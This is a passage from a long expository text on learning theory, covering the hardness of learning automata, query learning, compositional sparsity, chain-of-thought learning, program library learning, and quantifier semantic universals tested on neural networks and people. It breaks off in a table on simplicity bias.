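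The same holds for deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states according to a table, and outputs "yes" or "no" depending on its final state. A large quantum computer could break RSA, so this argument does not apply to quantum learners. But *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) lists three other assumptions under which automata are hard to learn, including one about a variant of noisy parity.

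Attias and colleagues proved similar results for regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use to find things like dates in a text. Automata and regular expressions can describe the same sets of strings, but one description may be much longer than the other. "The 20th symbol from the end is 1" takes 62 symbols as a regular expression. A deterministic automaton for it needs a state for each possible sequence of 20 binary symbols, which is 1,048,576 states. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, but between more limited notations the difference can be exponential. The choice of parts can therefore determine whether a concept has a short enough description to be learned.

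### Learning by asking

Automata become easy to learn if the learner can ask questions. The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define the two kinds of question used by Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm. In a membership query, the learner picks a string and asks whether it belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a string that the automaton misclassifies.

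Two beginnings of a string lead to the same state if no continuation ever separates them. L* searches for continuations that do. Suppose the concept is "the number of 1s is divisible by three":

1. The learner finds that the empty string belongs and "1" does not, so they lead to different states. "11" doesn't belong either, so for now it shares a state with "1".
2. The learner proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without any 1s. The teacher replies that "111" belongs too.
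3. "1" and "11" must therefore lead to different states, since adding another 1 gives a member in one case but not in the other. The learner adds this continuation to its table:

| String so far | Belongs as it is | Belongs after another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |

4. The string "111" has the same row as the empty string, so it leads back to the first state. The learner proposes the resulting three-state automaton, which is correct.

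Every wrong proposal reveals at least one new state, so learning an automaton with $n$ states takes at most $n$ proposals. The number of membership queries is polynomial in $n$ and the length of the teacher's counterexamples.

Few teachers can answer equivalence queries, which require checking a whole automaton, but Angluin (1988) explains in *Queries and Concept Learning* that random examples can replace them. A proposed automaton with an error rate above 5% has less than a 0.6% chance of classifying 100 random examples correctly. Membership queries and random examples are therefore enough to learn automata efficiently.

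Queries do not help with every notation. Angluin and Kharitonov showed this in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* using ciphers that stay secure even if an attacker can have chosen messages decrypted. A membership query amounts to such a request, so learning the cipher's decryption rule remains hard even with queries. Their result covers Boolean formulas and nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states and accept a string if any path ends in an accepting state. Attias and colleagues showed that queries also fail to make regular expressions learnable when the examples can come from any distribution. It is still unknown whether queries make them learnable when the examples are uniformly random strings.

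Angluin and Kharitonov's result also covers intersections of deterministic automata, where a string belongs to the concept only if every automaton in a list accepts it. A learner with queries could find each automaton separately, but may be unable to find them all when it sees only whether all of them accept a string. Combining learnable parts can therefore produce a concept that is hard to learn.

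### Functions with small parts

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argue that the size of the parts explains much of the success of deep learning. A function is compositionally sparse if a network of polynomially many simpler functions, each with only a few inputs, can compute it. The number of inputs to a part is its arity. For example, a product of eight numbers can be computed by a tree of seven multiplications, each with an arity of two.

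Approximating a smooth function of many inputs normally takes a very large number of parameters. With $n$ inputs and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a generic method needs about $\varepsilon^{-n/s}$ parameters, where $s$ measures how smooth the function is. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, gives the example of 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and $s = 1$, which requires $10^{1000}$ parameters. If the function is composed of parts with at most $k$ inputs each, a deep network with matching connections needs only about $\varepsilon^{-k/s}$ parameters per part. With the same error and smoothness, a function that combines 1,000 inputs in pairs has 999 parts with 100 parameters each, or about 100,000 parameters in total.

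This count leaves out how errors grow as they pass through the network. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a bound that depends on how much each level can amplify an error. The tree with 1,000 inputs has ten levels. If every level can double the errors it receives, an error of $\varepsilon$ at each level can grow to $1{,}023\varepsilon$. To keep the final error at 0.1, each part would then need about 100 million parameters instead of 100. That is still far below $10^{1000}$, but the number of parameters needed depends on error amplification as well as arity.

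Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, state that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. This is because a computer changes only a little at each step, and the change depends on a few symbols and its current state. Drawing each step as a layer of small gates turns a computation of polynomial length into a circuit of polynomial size, with at most about three inputs per gate.

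Compositional sparsity is so common that it cannot explain why some concepts are easier to learn than others. Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues caution that an efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning, and RSA decryption, which is also compositionally sparse, illustrates this. Training data for each part would make the decryption rule learnable, but the data would have to include the calculation's intermediate results, which would reveal the key.

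*Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (Kim, Sun and Liang, 2026) proves that a network recovers the right internal features as its training set grows, provided that its total number of hidden units grows more slowly than the number of examples. This holds even if the network has more parameters than examples. However, the proof assumes that a slightly noisy network with this structure generated the data, so it supports convergence on shared features only for learners that already have the right architecture.

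Poggio also speculates that language and abstract reasoning are easier for computers to learn than emotions, drives and bodily states, which may not have an efficient compositional description. If so, some of the concepts people care most about would be among the hardest for machines to learn, but Poggio presents this as an open question.

### Seeing the steps

Intermediate results can make even noisy parity easy to learn. Suppose there are 100 attributes with values 0 and 1, and the learner sees a running parity after each attribute. Each running parity is independently wrong 10% of the time. When an attribute equals 1, the true running parity changes if and only if the attribute belongs to the secret subset, so the learner can compare the running parities just before and after it. Each comparison is right 82% of the time, as when an agent flips attributes itself. With 70 random examples,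 a majority vote for each attribute identifies the whole subset with more than 98% probability.

Language models can learn from intermediate steps in the same way. They generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a chain of thought is the series of tokens that leads to an answer. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function, given a suitable set of worked examples for that function. A linear predictor cannot compute the parity of two attributes in one step, but it can over several, because choosing the most likely token at each step is a non-linear operation.

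Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network had no attention layers, which let transformers relate distant tokens. With worked examples, it did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs for a concept the concept's "length complexity". A more complex predictor can need fewer tokens. For parity over $n$ attributes, about $\log n$ can be enough, compared with about $n$ in earlier work.

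In Malach's framework, the learner may need a different rule for each step, so longer chains require more examples. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the same rule produces every token, as in a language model. If the rule comes from a finite class $F$, the finite-class bound applies with class size $|F|$, regardless of the chain's length or whether the learner sees the steps.

When the class of possible rules is infinite, showing the learner the intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. If the class has VC dimension $d$, learning a chain of $T$ steps from final answers alone can take a number of examples proportional to $dT$. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that this number can grow with $T$ at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. When the learner also sees the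 steps, the number does not depend on $T$.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the best possible rate for yes/no tokens by training several predictors on random resamples of the data and choosing each token by majority vote. A single predictor may go wrong somewhere in a long chain, but at any given step most of the predictors are usually right. For 1,000 steps and 95% confidence, 16 predictors are enough.

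The larger benefit is in computing time. A chain of 50 visible steps gives the learner 50 ordinary examples, each pairing the text so far with the next token. If the rule for a single step is easy to learn, the whole chain is too. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with linear thresholds, where the next bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits is large enough. When the steps are visible, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. If threshold circuits are hard to learn, no algorithm can learn efficiently from final answers alone, because repeated thresholds can imitate such circuits. Kearns and Valiant's argument from RSA is one reason to believe these circuits are hard to learn.

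Joshi and colleagues then constructed a class of rules that can carry out any program. They model programs as Turing machines, simple computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. A machine with 20 states has a table of 60 entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol (0, 1 or blank). Each entry specifies one of 120 possible actions, so there are $120^{60}$ possible machines. The finite-class bound implies that about 5,800 examples are enough to learn any of them, however many steps it runs. Finding the machine from its answers alone may be intractable, but a learner that also sees the machine's steps learns one entry of the table from each step.

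These theorems assume that the learner sees the steps that actually produced the answer. When people explain their reasoning, they often leave out steps or give reasons they did not use. As in the brain-dump model, the learner also learns the teacher's way of dividing up the problem.

### Building a library of parts

A learner without a teacher can make its own parts by storing pieces of solutions that worked. Suppose a language has 20 basic operations and a program needs 12 of them in sequence. There are about $4\times10^{15}$ such sequences. If the learner has added ten useful functions to its library and can now write the program in four steps, there are only $30^4$, or 810,000, possible sequences.

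Each stored part gives the search more options at each step, so a part is worth storing only if the learner will reuse it. One way to choose parts is to store those that shorten the total description. Writing out an eight-symbol fragment in two programs takes 16 symbols, while defining it once and calling it twice takes about ten. If the fragment occurs only once, defining it makes the total longer.

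DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis, Tenenbaum and colleagues published in 2021, turned this into a learning system with three repeating phases. It first searched for programs that solved a set of tasks, using a neural network to suggest which parts to try. It then looked for fragments that the solutions had in common, and added to its library those that reduced the combined length of the library and the programs. Finally, it trained the network on the solutions and on random programs built from the new library.

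DreamCoder started with basic operations on lists and built functions for filtering a list, finding its maximum and finding its $n$th largest element. It then used these functions to sort lists. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the same sorting program by brute force from the original operations would take more than $10^{72}$ years. Kumar and colleagues used this kind of library learning to obtain the reusable subroutines in their board experiments.

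Later systems removed some of the bottlenecks. Stitch, from 2023, finds shared fragments thousands of times faster. LILO, which followed soon after, combines Stitch with a language model that writes candidate programs and gives each new function a name and a description. The descriptions made the functions easier for people to read and helped the language model reuse them.

None of these systems guarantees that the learner will find a useful library. The learner has to solve some tasks with the parts it already has, just as a network learning a staircase function needs an easy first step. It gets no such partial successes with a concept like RSA decryption. The library also depends on the tasks, so two learners with different tasks may end up with different parts, even if they start with the same operations and measure of simplicity.

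### Grammars that learners can find

Children learn to combine words into sentences they have never heard, usually without anyone explaining the grammar. A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold seemed to show that this was impossible from examples alone. In Gold's model, the learner sees only grammatical sentences, in any order that eventually includes all of them. If the possible languages include every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner is guaranteed to settle on the right one. A hostile teacher can present a finite set of sentences until the learner guesses that they are the whole language, then add a new sentence and repeat this forever. Many linguists concluded that children must be born with knowledge that rules out most languages.

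Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, give two reasons to reject this conclusion. First, parents do not try to mislead the child. If the child hears sentences drawn at random from a reasonable distribution, the continued absence of a sentence is evidence that it is ungrammatical, much as in the number game. Second, Gold's theorem limits which languages a learner can reliably learn, not which it can consider, so it doesn't show which hypotheses are built into the child. For example, a learner that memorises 1,000 sentences cannot learn a language with a million, yet it could output any finite list of sentences it received.

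Clark and Lappin argue that the real obstacle to learning a grammar is computation. A learner may have enough sentences to identify a grammar but no efficient way to find it, as with the automata of Kearns and Valiant. Children still learn grammars more complex than any automaton. This is possible because hardness results concern the worst case, and human languages may belong to an easier subset.

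Clark and Lappin think the grammars in this subset are "objective", meaning their basic categories correspond to observable patterns in the language. The states that L* finds are objective in this sense, because each is a set of beginnings that allow the same continuations. Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud applied a similar idea to phrases. If "the dog barks", "the cat barks" and "I saw the dog" are grammatical, their learner puts "dog" and "cat" in one category and infers "I saw the cat". In languages where this inference is always valid, the learner can find the grammar efficiently from positive examples.

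English is not such a language, because a learner who heard "they can leave", "they might leave" and "open the can" would wrongly accept "open the might". Later algorithms therefore allow overlapping categories, and some handle sentence structures that simple phrase grammars cannot describe. Clark and Lappin regard these results as promising, though the classes of languages are still limited. Large language models have since learned to write grammatical text from text alone, which supports the idea that learning from data is computationally feasible. However, they train on far more words than a child hears.

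Objective categories also make it more likely that different learners will share concepts. Every set of strings that a deterministic automaton can recognise has exactly one smallest deterministic automaton, apart from the names of its states. Two learners that both find it therefore have the same states, whatever methods they used. Nondeterministic automata and regular expressions lack this property, since the same set can have several equally short descriptions with different parts. A preference for short descriptions ensures that learners agree on the parts only if the notation gives each concept a single shortest description.

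### Kosoy's search for guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, wants to find out which properties of the world make efficient learning possible and to prove guarantees for learners that exploit them. One reason is that an AI system may have to infer people's goals from its training data, and nobody can be sure it will infer the right ones without a guarantee about how it generalises. Another is that a theory of alignment needs a formal definition of human values. Kosoy expects this definition to describe a person's values as the goals the person is, in some precise sense, good at achieving. Such a definition would also require a theory of what efficient learners can achieve.

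Kosoy conjectures that compositionality is a key missing ingredient. It is very general, since people use it in almost all their thinking about the world, but particular forms of it may be restrictive enough to make learning efficient. The restriction matters because every efficiently computable function is compositional in Poggio's sense, including functions that are probably impossible to learn from examples.

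One way to learn compositionally is to build a model one part at a time. The learner then needs a way to represent an unfinished model, which predicts some things and leaves others open. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis can allow several outcomes, and the learner may predict several at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and no outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. If the true hypothesis allows rain or cloud tomorrow and it rains, "rain or cloud" and "rain" are both correct. "Cloud" is wrong because it leaves out rain, and "rain or snow" is wrong because the true hypothesis rules out snow.

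Kosoy measures success by the number of mistakes over $N$ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible learner makes a constant number of mistakes, about $\sqrt{N}$ mistakes (100 over 10,000 rounds), or about $N$ mistakes, depending on the class of hypotheses. This result establishes which classes are learnable with partial models, but not whether a learner can make the predictions in a reasonable time.

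Kosoy also defined a dimension that measures how hard a class is to learn in this setting. In work outside the paper, she found that it behaves well under some ways of splitting a class into simpler ones. But her attempts to turn this into computationally efficient compositional algorithms had produced little when she announced the paper in 2025. She was more optimistic about other approaches, such as an easier version of the problem in which the learner predicts a single outcome and only the hypotheses can be ambiguous.

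## Whether ease of learning predicts the meanings languages give words

If people tend to adopt concepts that are easy to learn, ease of learning should help predict which meanings have their own words. We can test this directly because even unrelated languages share some properties of meaning, called semantic universals. For example, English has the simple words "some" and "most" but needs a phrase to say "an even number of", and linguists know of no language that has a simple word for it. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) argue that learning explains many such gaps. They hypothesize that languages tend to give single words to meanings that are easier to learn and use phrases for harder ones.

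### Three universals about quantifiers

Most of the evidence concerns determiners, which are words such as "every", "most" and "few" that combine with a noun. In "most students passed", the determiner relates the set $A$ of students to the set $B$ of people who passed. Linguists call such a relation a quantifier. They have proposed that the quantifiers behind simple determiners have three properties:

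- They are monotone. Either enlarging $B$ never makes a true sentence false (upward monotone), or shrinking $B$ never does (downward monotone). "Many people ride a heavy bike to work" implies "many people ride a bike to work", so "many" is upward monotone. "Few" is downward monotone, and "an even number of" is neither.
- They are quantity-based, meaning that only the sizes of the sets matter. "At least three people in the queue are tall" stays true if people change places, but "the first three people in the queue are tall" may not.
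- They are conservative, meaning that only the members of $A$ matter. "Every student passed" is equivalent to "every student is a student who passed". Suppose "equi students are at the park" meant that the number of students equals the number of people at the park. "Equi" would not be conservative, because its truth would also depend on people who aren't students.

The first universal also allows combinations of monotone quantifiers, such as "exactly three", which means "at least three and at most three". Polish has a simple word of this kind, *kilka*, which dictionaries usually translate as "between three and nine".

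Together, the universals exclude nearly every possible meaning. Each of ten objects can be in $A$ only, in $B$ only, in both or in neither, so there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ situations and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible quantifiers. Of these quantifiers, $2^{286}$ are quantity-based, $2^{66}$ are also conservative, and fewer than a billion are monotone as well. By the finite-class bound with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, adding monotonicity to the other two universals reduces the number of examples a learner needs from about 975 to about 470.

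Any rule that excluded as many meanings as the universals do would shrink this search just as much, so the smaller search cannot explain why languages have these universals in particular. A learner might also quickly rule out the excluded meanings without such a rule. In a simulation by Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, restricting a Bayesian learner to conservative meanings did not make determiners much easier to learn. The ease of learning hypothesis makes the more specific prediction that a learner free to consider all kinds of meaning will learn meanings with the three properties faster.

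### Networks that start without a language

This prediction is hard to test on people because they already speak languages that follow the universals and may expect new words to do the same. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *Learnability and semantic universals*, therefore trained neural networks from scratch. Each network received up to 20 objects one at a time, with a code for whether each was in $A$ only, $B$ only, both or neither. It also received a label for one of two invented determiners, and was trained to classify the sentence with that determiner as true or false. The networks were LSTMs, a standard type that keeps a memory as it processes a sequence, and they had no known built-in preference for monotone meanings.

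In the first experiment, one label meant "at least 4" and the other meant "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not monotone. Over 30 training runs, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recorded the first point at which a network's accuracy on new situations exceeded 95% and its average accuracy from then on was also above 95%. The networks reached this point earlier for "at least 4", and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 3\times10^{-10}$). The networks also learned the downward monotone "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2".

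The networks learned "at least 3" faster than "the first 3", as the quantity universal predicts. LSTMs can forget the start of a long sequence, which might have made "the first 3" harder, so Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also compared "at least 3" with "the last 3", which depends less on early objects. "At least 3" was still clearly easier.

These experiments compared a few hand-picked pairs. To test many more meanings, researchers needed a measure of how close a quantifier comes to being monotone. The degree of monotonicity compares a quantifier with the narrowest monotone one that includes it, such as "at least 3" for "between 3 and 5". The degree is the fraction by which knowing whether the monotone quantifier is true reduces uncertainty about whether the original is true. If all counts from 0 to 7 are equally likely, "at least 4" has a degree of 1 and "between 3 and 5" a degree of 0.36.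 "An even number" has a degree of 0, because zero is even and the only upward monotone quantifier that includes zero is always true.

Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) used a grammar to generate a wide range of quantifiers and trained neural networks on them. Less monotone quantifiers were harder to learn. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that the quantifiers' order of difficulty is similar for LSTMs and transformers.

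Tests on other kinds of words also support the hypothesis. Colour terms around the world tend to cover convex regions of colour space, the property Gärdenfors proposed for natural concepts. In 2020, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generated many artificial systems that divided this space into seven colours. They measured a colour's convexity as the share it filled of its convex hull, the smallest convex region containing it. Neural networks learned the more convex systems more accurately, and convexity predicted accuracy better than the other geometric properties tested.

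Verbs such as "know" can take either a statement or a question. "Ann knows that Bob won" implies that Bob won. If Bob won, "Ann knows who won" also implies that Ann knows that Bob won. "Know" therefore requires truth in both uses, whereas "be certain" requires it in neither, since people can be certain of something false. A proposed universal is that no verb requires truth in only one of the two uses. Steinert-Threlkeld invented two verbs that break this rule. "Knopinion" means "know" before a question but "have an opinion" before a statement, and "wondows" means "be uncertain" before a question but "know" before a statement. After the same amount of training, neural networks were less accurate on both invented verbs than on "know" and "be certain".

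### What people find easy

In *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) tested all three quantifier universals on 372 English-speaking adults. Each participant learned one of eight meanings for the invented word "gleeb". In each of 84 training trials, they saw a sentence such as "Gleeb of the squares are red" above a row of up to eight shapes, judged whether it was true, and then found out whether they were right. They then took a 12-trial test without feedback, where 10 correct answers counted as better than chance.

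| Meaning of "gleeb" | Property it lacks | Average accuracy | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | none | 81% | 51% |
| at most 2 | none | 67% | 30% |
| between 3 and 6 | monotone | 67% | 22% |
| an even number | monotone | 58% | 22% |
| the first 3 | quantity-based | 70% | 24% |
| the last 3 | quantity-based | 70% | 23% |
| not all | none | 67% | 43% |
| not only | conservative | 53% | 4% |

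People learned "at least 3" significantly better than the two non-monotone meanings and the two that depend on order. They also learned "not all" better than "not only". But they did not learn "at most 2", which is also monotone, significantly better than "an even number". Both of these meanings are true when none of the shapes has the right colour, and people judged such cases correctly only half the time. This experiment is therefore good evidence that upward monotone meanings are easier to learn, but not that downward monotone ones are.

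At the end, participants typed what they thought "gleeb" meant. Many had guessed a familiar word such as "most" or "half", which might have favoured meanings that resemble existing words. Ramotowska and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after grouping people by whether they had named the right determiner, a wrong one, or none. "At least 3" was still easier to learn than "an even number", and "not all" than "not only", but the advantage of quantity-based meanings was no longer significant. This adjustment may hide a real effect, however, because more people will name the right meaning if it is easier to learn.

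Whether a phrase's meaning satisfied the universals affected accuracy more than how often the phrase occurs in English. Even so, no experiment on adults can fully remove the influence of the languages they speak. Experiments on baboons avoid this problem, and in 2019 Emmanuel Chemla, Isabelle Dautriche and colleagues found that baboons learn rules about quantities more easily when the accepted quantities have no gaps. Monotone rules and rules such as "between 3 and 6" meet this condition, but "an even number" does not. The baboons learned monotone rules no faster than other rules without gaps, so the results support a bias towards convexity but not a separate one towards monotonicity.

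### From a learner's bias to a language

A bias in individual learners does not automatically become a property of languages. In models of iterated learning, each generation learns from the previous one's judgements and then teaches the next. In *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) simulated 300 generations of ten small neural networks each. The simulations began with random quantifiers, which are almost never close to monotone. Each new network was trained on its parent's judgements of a limited number of situations and had to generalise to the rest. For many settings of the amount of data and training, the quantifiers' degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1.

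For Bayesian learners, we can calculate where such a chain ends up. Suppose all learners have the same prior $p(h)$ over languages, and each one picks a language at random according to its posterior after seeing data $d$ from its parent. If the parents' languages are distributed according to the prior, the children's languages follow the distribution

$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d)\sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h').$$

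Once the distribution of languages matches the learners' prior, it therefore stays the same from one generation to the next. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that chains of such learners converge to this distribution from any starting language, provided that every language can eventually change into every other.

The chain may also strengthen a weak bias, depending on how learners choose between meanings. Suppose a word could have a monotone or a non-monotone meaning, and learners give the monotone one a prior of 60%. In each generation, 90% of children see an example that shows which meaning their parent uses, and they adopt it. The other 10% rely on their prior. If they choose at random according to the prior, a non-monotone word becomes monotone with probability 6% per generation, and a monotone word becomes non-monotone with probability 4%. In the long run, 60% of such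 words are monotone, matching the prior.

If undecided learners instead always pick the more probable meaning, each non-monotone word has a 10% chance of becoming monotone in each generation, and monotone words never change back. After 50 generations, 99.5% of the words that started out non-monotone have become monotone. Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths described this kind of amplification in 2007.

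A universal with almost no exceptions therefore requires either a strong bias in each learner or a way of learning that amplifies a weak one, unless some other pressure helps. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that no comparable theorem gives the end point for neural networks. Carcassi and colleagues' simulation is evidence that the bias of one kind of network can be enough, but it does not show how people's biases combine.

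### Ease of learning or short descriptions

Perhaps some meanings have their own words, and are easier to learn, because they are shorter to describe. Iris van de Pol and colleagues tested this in 2023 by generating tens of thousands of quantifiers in a logical language. On average, quantifiers that were monotone, quantity-based or conservative had shorter descriptions than those that were not.

To separate the two explanations, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik used both description length and ease of learning to predict how monotone the quantifiers in Haberland's data were. Ease of learning was a much stronger predictor than description length. Adding it to description length explained significantly more of the variation, while the reverse explained very little more.

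This favours ease of learning, but the regression only covers how monotone the generated quantifiers are. It has no data on which meanings languages have words for. Description length also depends on the notation, so a different logical language might have predicted monotonicity better. For example, an automaton that reads the objects one by one needs two states to tell whether a count is even but four to recognise "at least 3". Measured by number of states, "an even number" is the simpler meaning, although people find it harder.

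The choice of logical operators matters just as much. Four two-valued features allow 65,536 yes/no categories. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, a language with nine operators can express each category in at most eight symbols, but one with only "or" and "not" needs up to 35. When Fausto Carcassi and Szymanik simulated attempts to infer people's operators from how they learn, fewer than 1% of the experiments recovered the true set.

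Ease of learning could have a similar problem, because it depends on the learner. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conjecture that all sufficiently general learners rank meanings in roughly the same order of difficulty. They acknowledge that the no-free-lunch theorem rules this out for arbitrary sets of meanings, so the conjecture can hold only for the kinds of meaning that natural languages use. If it does hold for those, it would be a strong reason to expect different learners to favour the same concepts.

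The agreement between LSTMs and transformers only weakly supports the conjecture, since both are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Comparing networks with people is a stronger test, and the results match only in part. Networks learned a downward monotone meaning faster than a non-monotone one, but people showed no significant difference between "at most 2", which is downward monotone, and "an even number", which is non-monotone. The experiments used different meanings and tasks, so this mismatch does not refute the conjecture, but nobody has yet shown that the order in which meanings get harder to learn is the same for people and networks.

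### Words that are useful as well as simple

Another explanation is that languages balance simplicity against informativeness. Suppose speakers need to communicate four equally common meanings. With one word for all four, a listener guesses the right meaning 25% of the time. Two words that cover two meanings each raise this to 50%, and four words raise it to 100%, but a larger vocabulary makes the language less simple. A language is efficient if any simpler language would be less informative and any more informative language would be less simple. Steinert-Threlkeld found in 2021 that artificial sets of quantifiers closer to this ideal tended to be more monotone.

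Words such as "must" and "may" provide a test on real languages. "Must" can express what the evidence implies ("it must be raining") or what the rules require ("you must upload your homework"). In St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia, the word *k'a* can mean either "must" or "may", but only about evidence. Linguists have proposed that no language has a word that can express what the evidence allows and what the rules require, but not what the evidence implies or what the rules allow.

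Nathaniel Imel, Qingxia Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld compared 27 languages with artificial alternatives. The real languages were more efficient on average, and in every optimally efficient language, all words of this kind followed the proposed universal. Efficiency here balances usefulness against simplicity, and simplicity is again measured by description length in a logical notation, so the result does not separate the two. But it shows that the pattern can arise without a separate bias towards it.

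Other studies suggest that communication shapes languages separately from ease of learning. Kenny Smith and Jennifer Culbertson found in 2025 that people developed an efficient way of marking who does what to whom when they used an artificial language to communicate, but not when they only learned it. For colour words, Imel and Noga Zaslavsky found that efficiency distinguished real systems from hypothetical variants better than convexity did, and that convexity added little once efficiency was known. Two learners who find the same concepts easy might therefore settle on different ones if they need to communicate about different things or do not communicate at all.

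Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that almost all these studies show that some pressure is enough to favour a universal, but they don't show that the universal would disappear without it. Monotonicity alone now has three such explanations: ease of learning, short descriptions and efficient communication. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose removing one pressure at a time, for example by having people learn an artificial language, then use it with a partner, then teach it to someone else.

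### The case of conservativity

Conservativity is the hardest of the three universals to explain by ease of learning. In the 2019 experiments, networks learned the conservative "not all" and the non-conservative "not only" equally fast. They also learned "most" no faster than an invented quantifier that is true when $A$ has more members than $B$.

These results provide little evidence about the hypothesis, because the networks' input encoded $A$ and $B$ symmetrically. "Not all" is true if some object is in $A$ only, and "not only" is true if some object is in $B$ only. Swapping the codes for these two kinds of object turns one task into the other, so neither should be easier for the network to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledged that they expected no difference. Description length does not distinguish the two either, since they are equally long in van de Pol's logical language.

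People do treat the two sets differently, but experiments with human learners have given mixed results. In 2013, Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz found that children learned "not all" better than "not only". They tested only ten children per meaning and gave each child five training examples. Spenader and de Villiers found no advantage for conservative meanings in four follow-up experiments with children and adults, but their groups were just as small, and participants learned neither "not all" nor "not only" well enough for a clear comparison.

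Both meanings also involve negation, which may slow learning. Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou, in *Unlearnability of non-conservative quantifiers*, therefore used a different pair. Some adults were taught that "gleeb frogs are green" meant that all but one of the frogs were green, and others that there was one more frog than there were green things. People learned the first meaning, which is conservative, much better. According to Ramotowska and colleagues, many participants failed on non-conservative determiners even after an explicit explanation, but non-conservative verbs were no harder to learn than conservative ones.

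The sentence around a new word also affects how easily people learn it. In the 2026 experiment, 46 people had to learn "not only" from sentences like "gleeb of the circles are red", and only two scored above chance. English allows this pattern with "most" or "some" but not with "only". An earlier experiment by Ramotowska left out "of the", and people learned "not all" and "not only" about equally well. The difficulty may therefore come from the new word's grammatical role rather than its meaning.

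The English word "only" supports this interpretation. "Only cats are pets" is a claim about pets that are not cats, so "only" would break the universal if it were a determiner. Most linguists classify it as an adverb instead, but it is still a short, common word with a non-conservative meaning, which would be surprising if such meanings were too hard to learn.

Some linguists therefore argue that conservativity comes from how grammar combines words. On one account, the rules for building sentences would make any sentence with a non-conservative determiner equivalent to one with a conservative determiner. On another, a determiner restricts attention to the set named by the noun, so objects outside that set cannot affect whether the sentence is true. If either account is right, a learner without human grammar could find the same meanings easy to learn as people do and still have no reason to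 prefer conservative ones.

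## Which concepts trained networks adopt, and how far they agree

The quantifier experiments measured how quickly a network learns each meaning separately. Ordinary training data usually fit many concepts, and a network can reach low error with any of them. If ease of learning predicts which concept a network adopts, the network should adopt the easiest one that fits the data, even if people would choose a different one.

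### Simple features and predictive features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. One feature was simple, with high values for all "yes" examples and low values for all "no" examples. For the others, "yes" and "no" examples alternated across five bands of values, so a classifier needed several thresholds to use them. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the examples to find out which ones the network relied on. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features didn't affect it.

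Similarly, when images stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck, networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. On another dataset, they relied on a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy instead of complex ones that allowed 100%.

These datasets are artificial, and later work found a less extreme bias in more realistic settings. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. Deep networks relied on easily extracted features more than their predictive value justified, sometimes favoring them over more predictive ones. Common vision architectures also relied too much on incidental features of natural images.

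The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network tends to adopt the concept $p$ with the smallest total description length,

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the concept, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and three concepts have these invented costs:

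| Concept | Bits to describe | Extra bits per example | Shortest in total for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background of the photo | 100 | 0.5 | fewer than 2,250 examples |
| Anatomy of the bird | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,250 to 90,000 examples |
| Anatomy plus clues to where the photo was taken | 10,000 | 0 | more than 90,000 examples |

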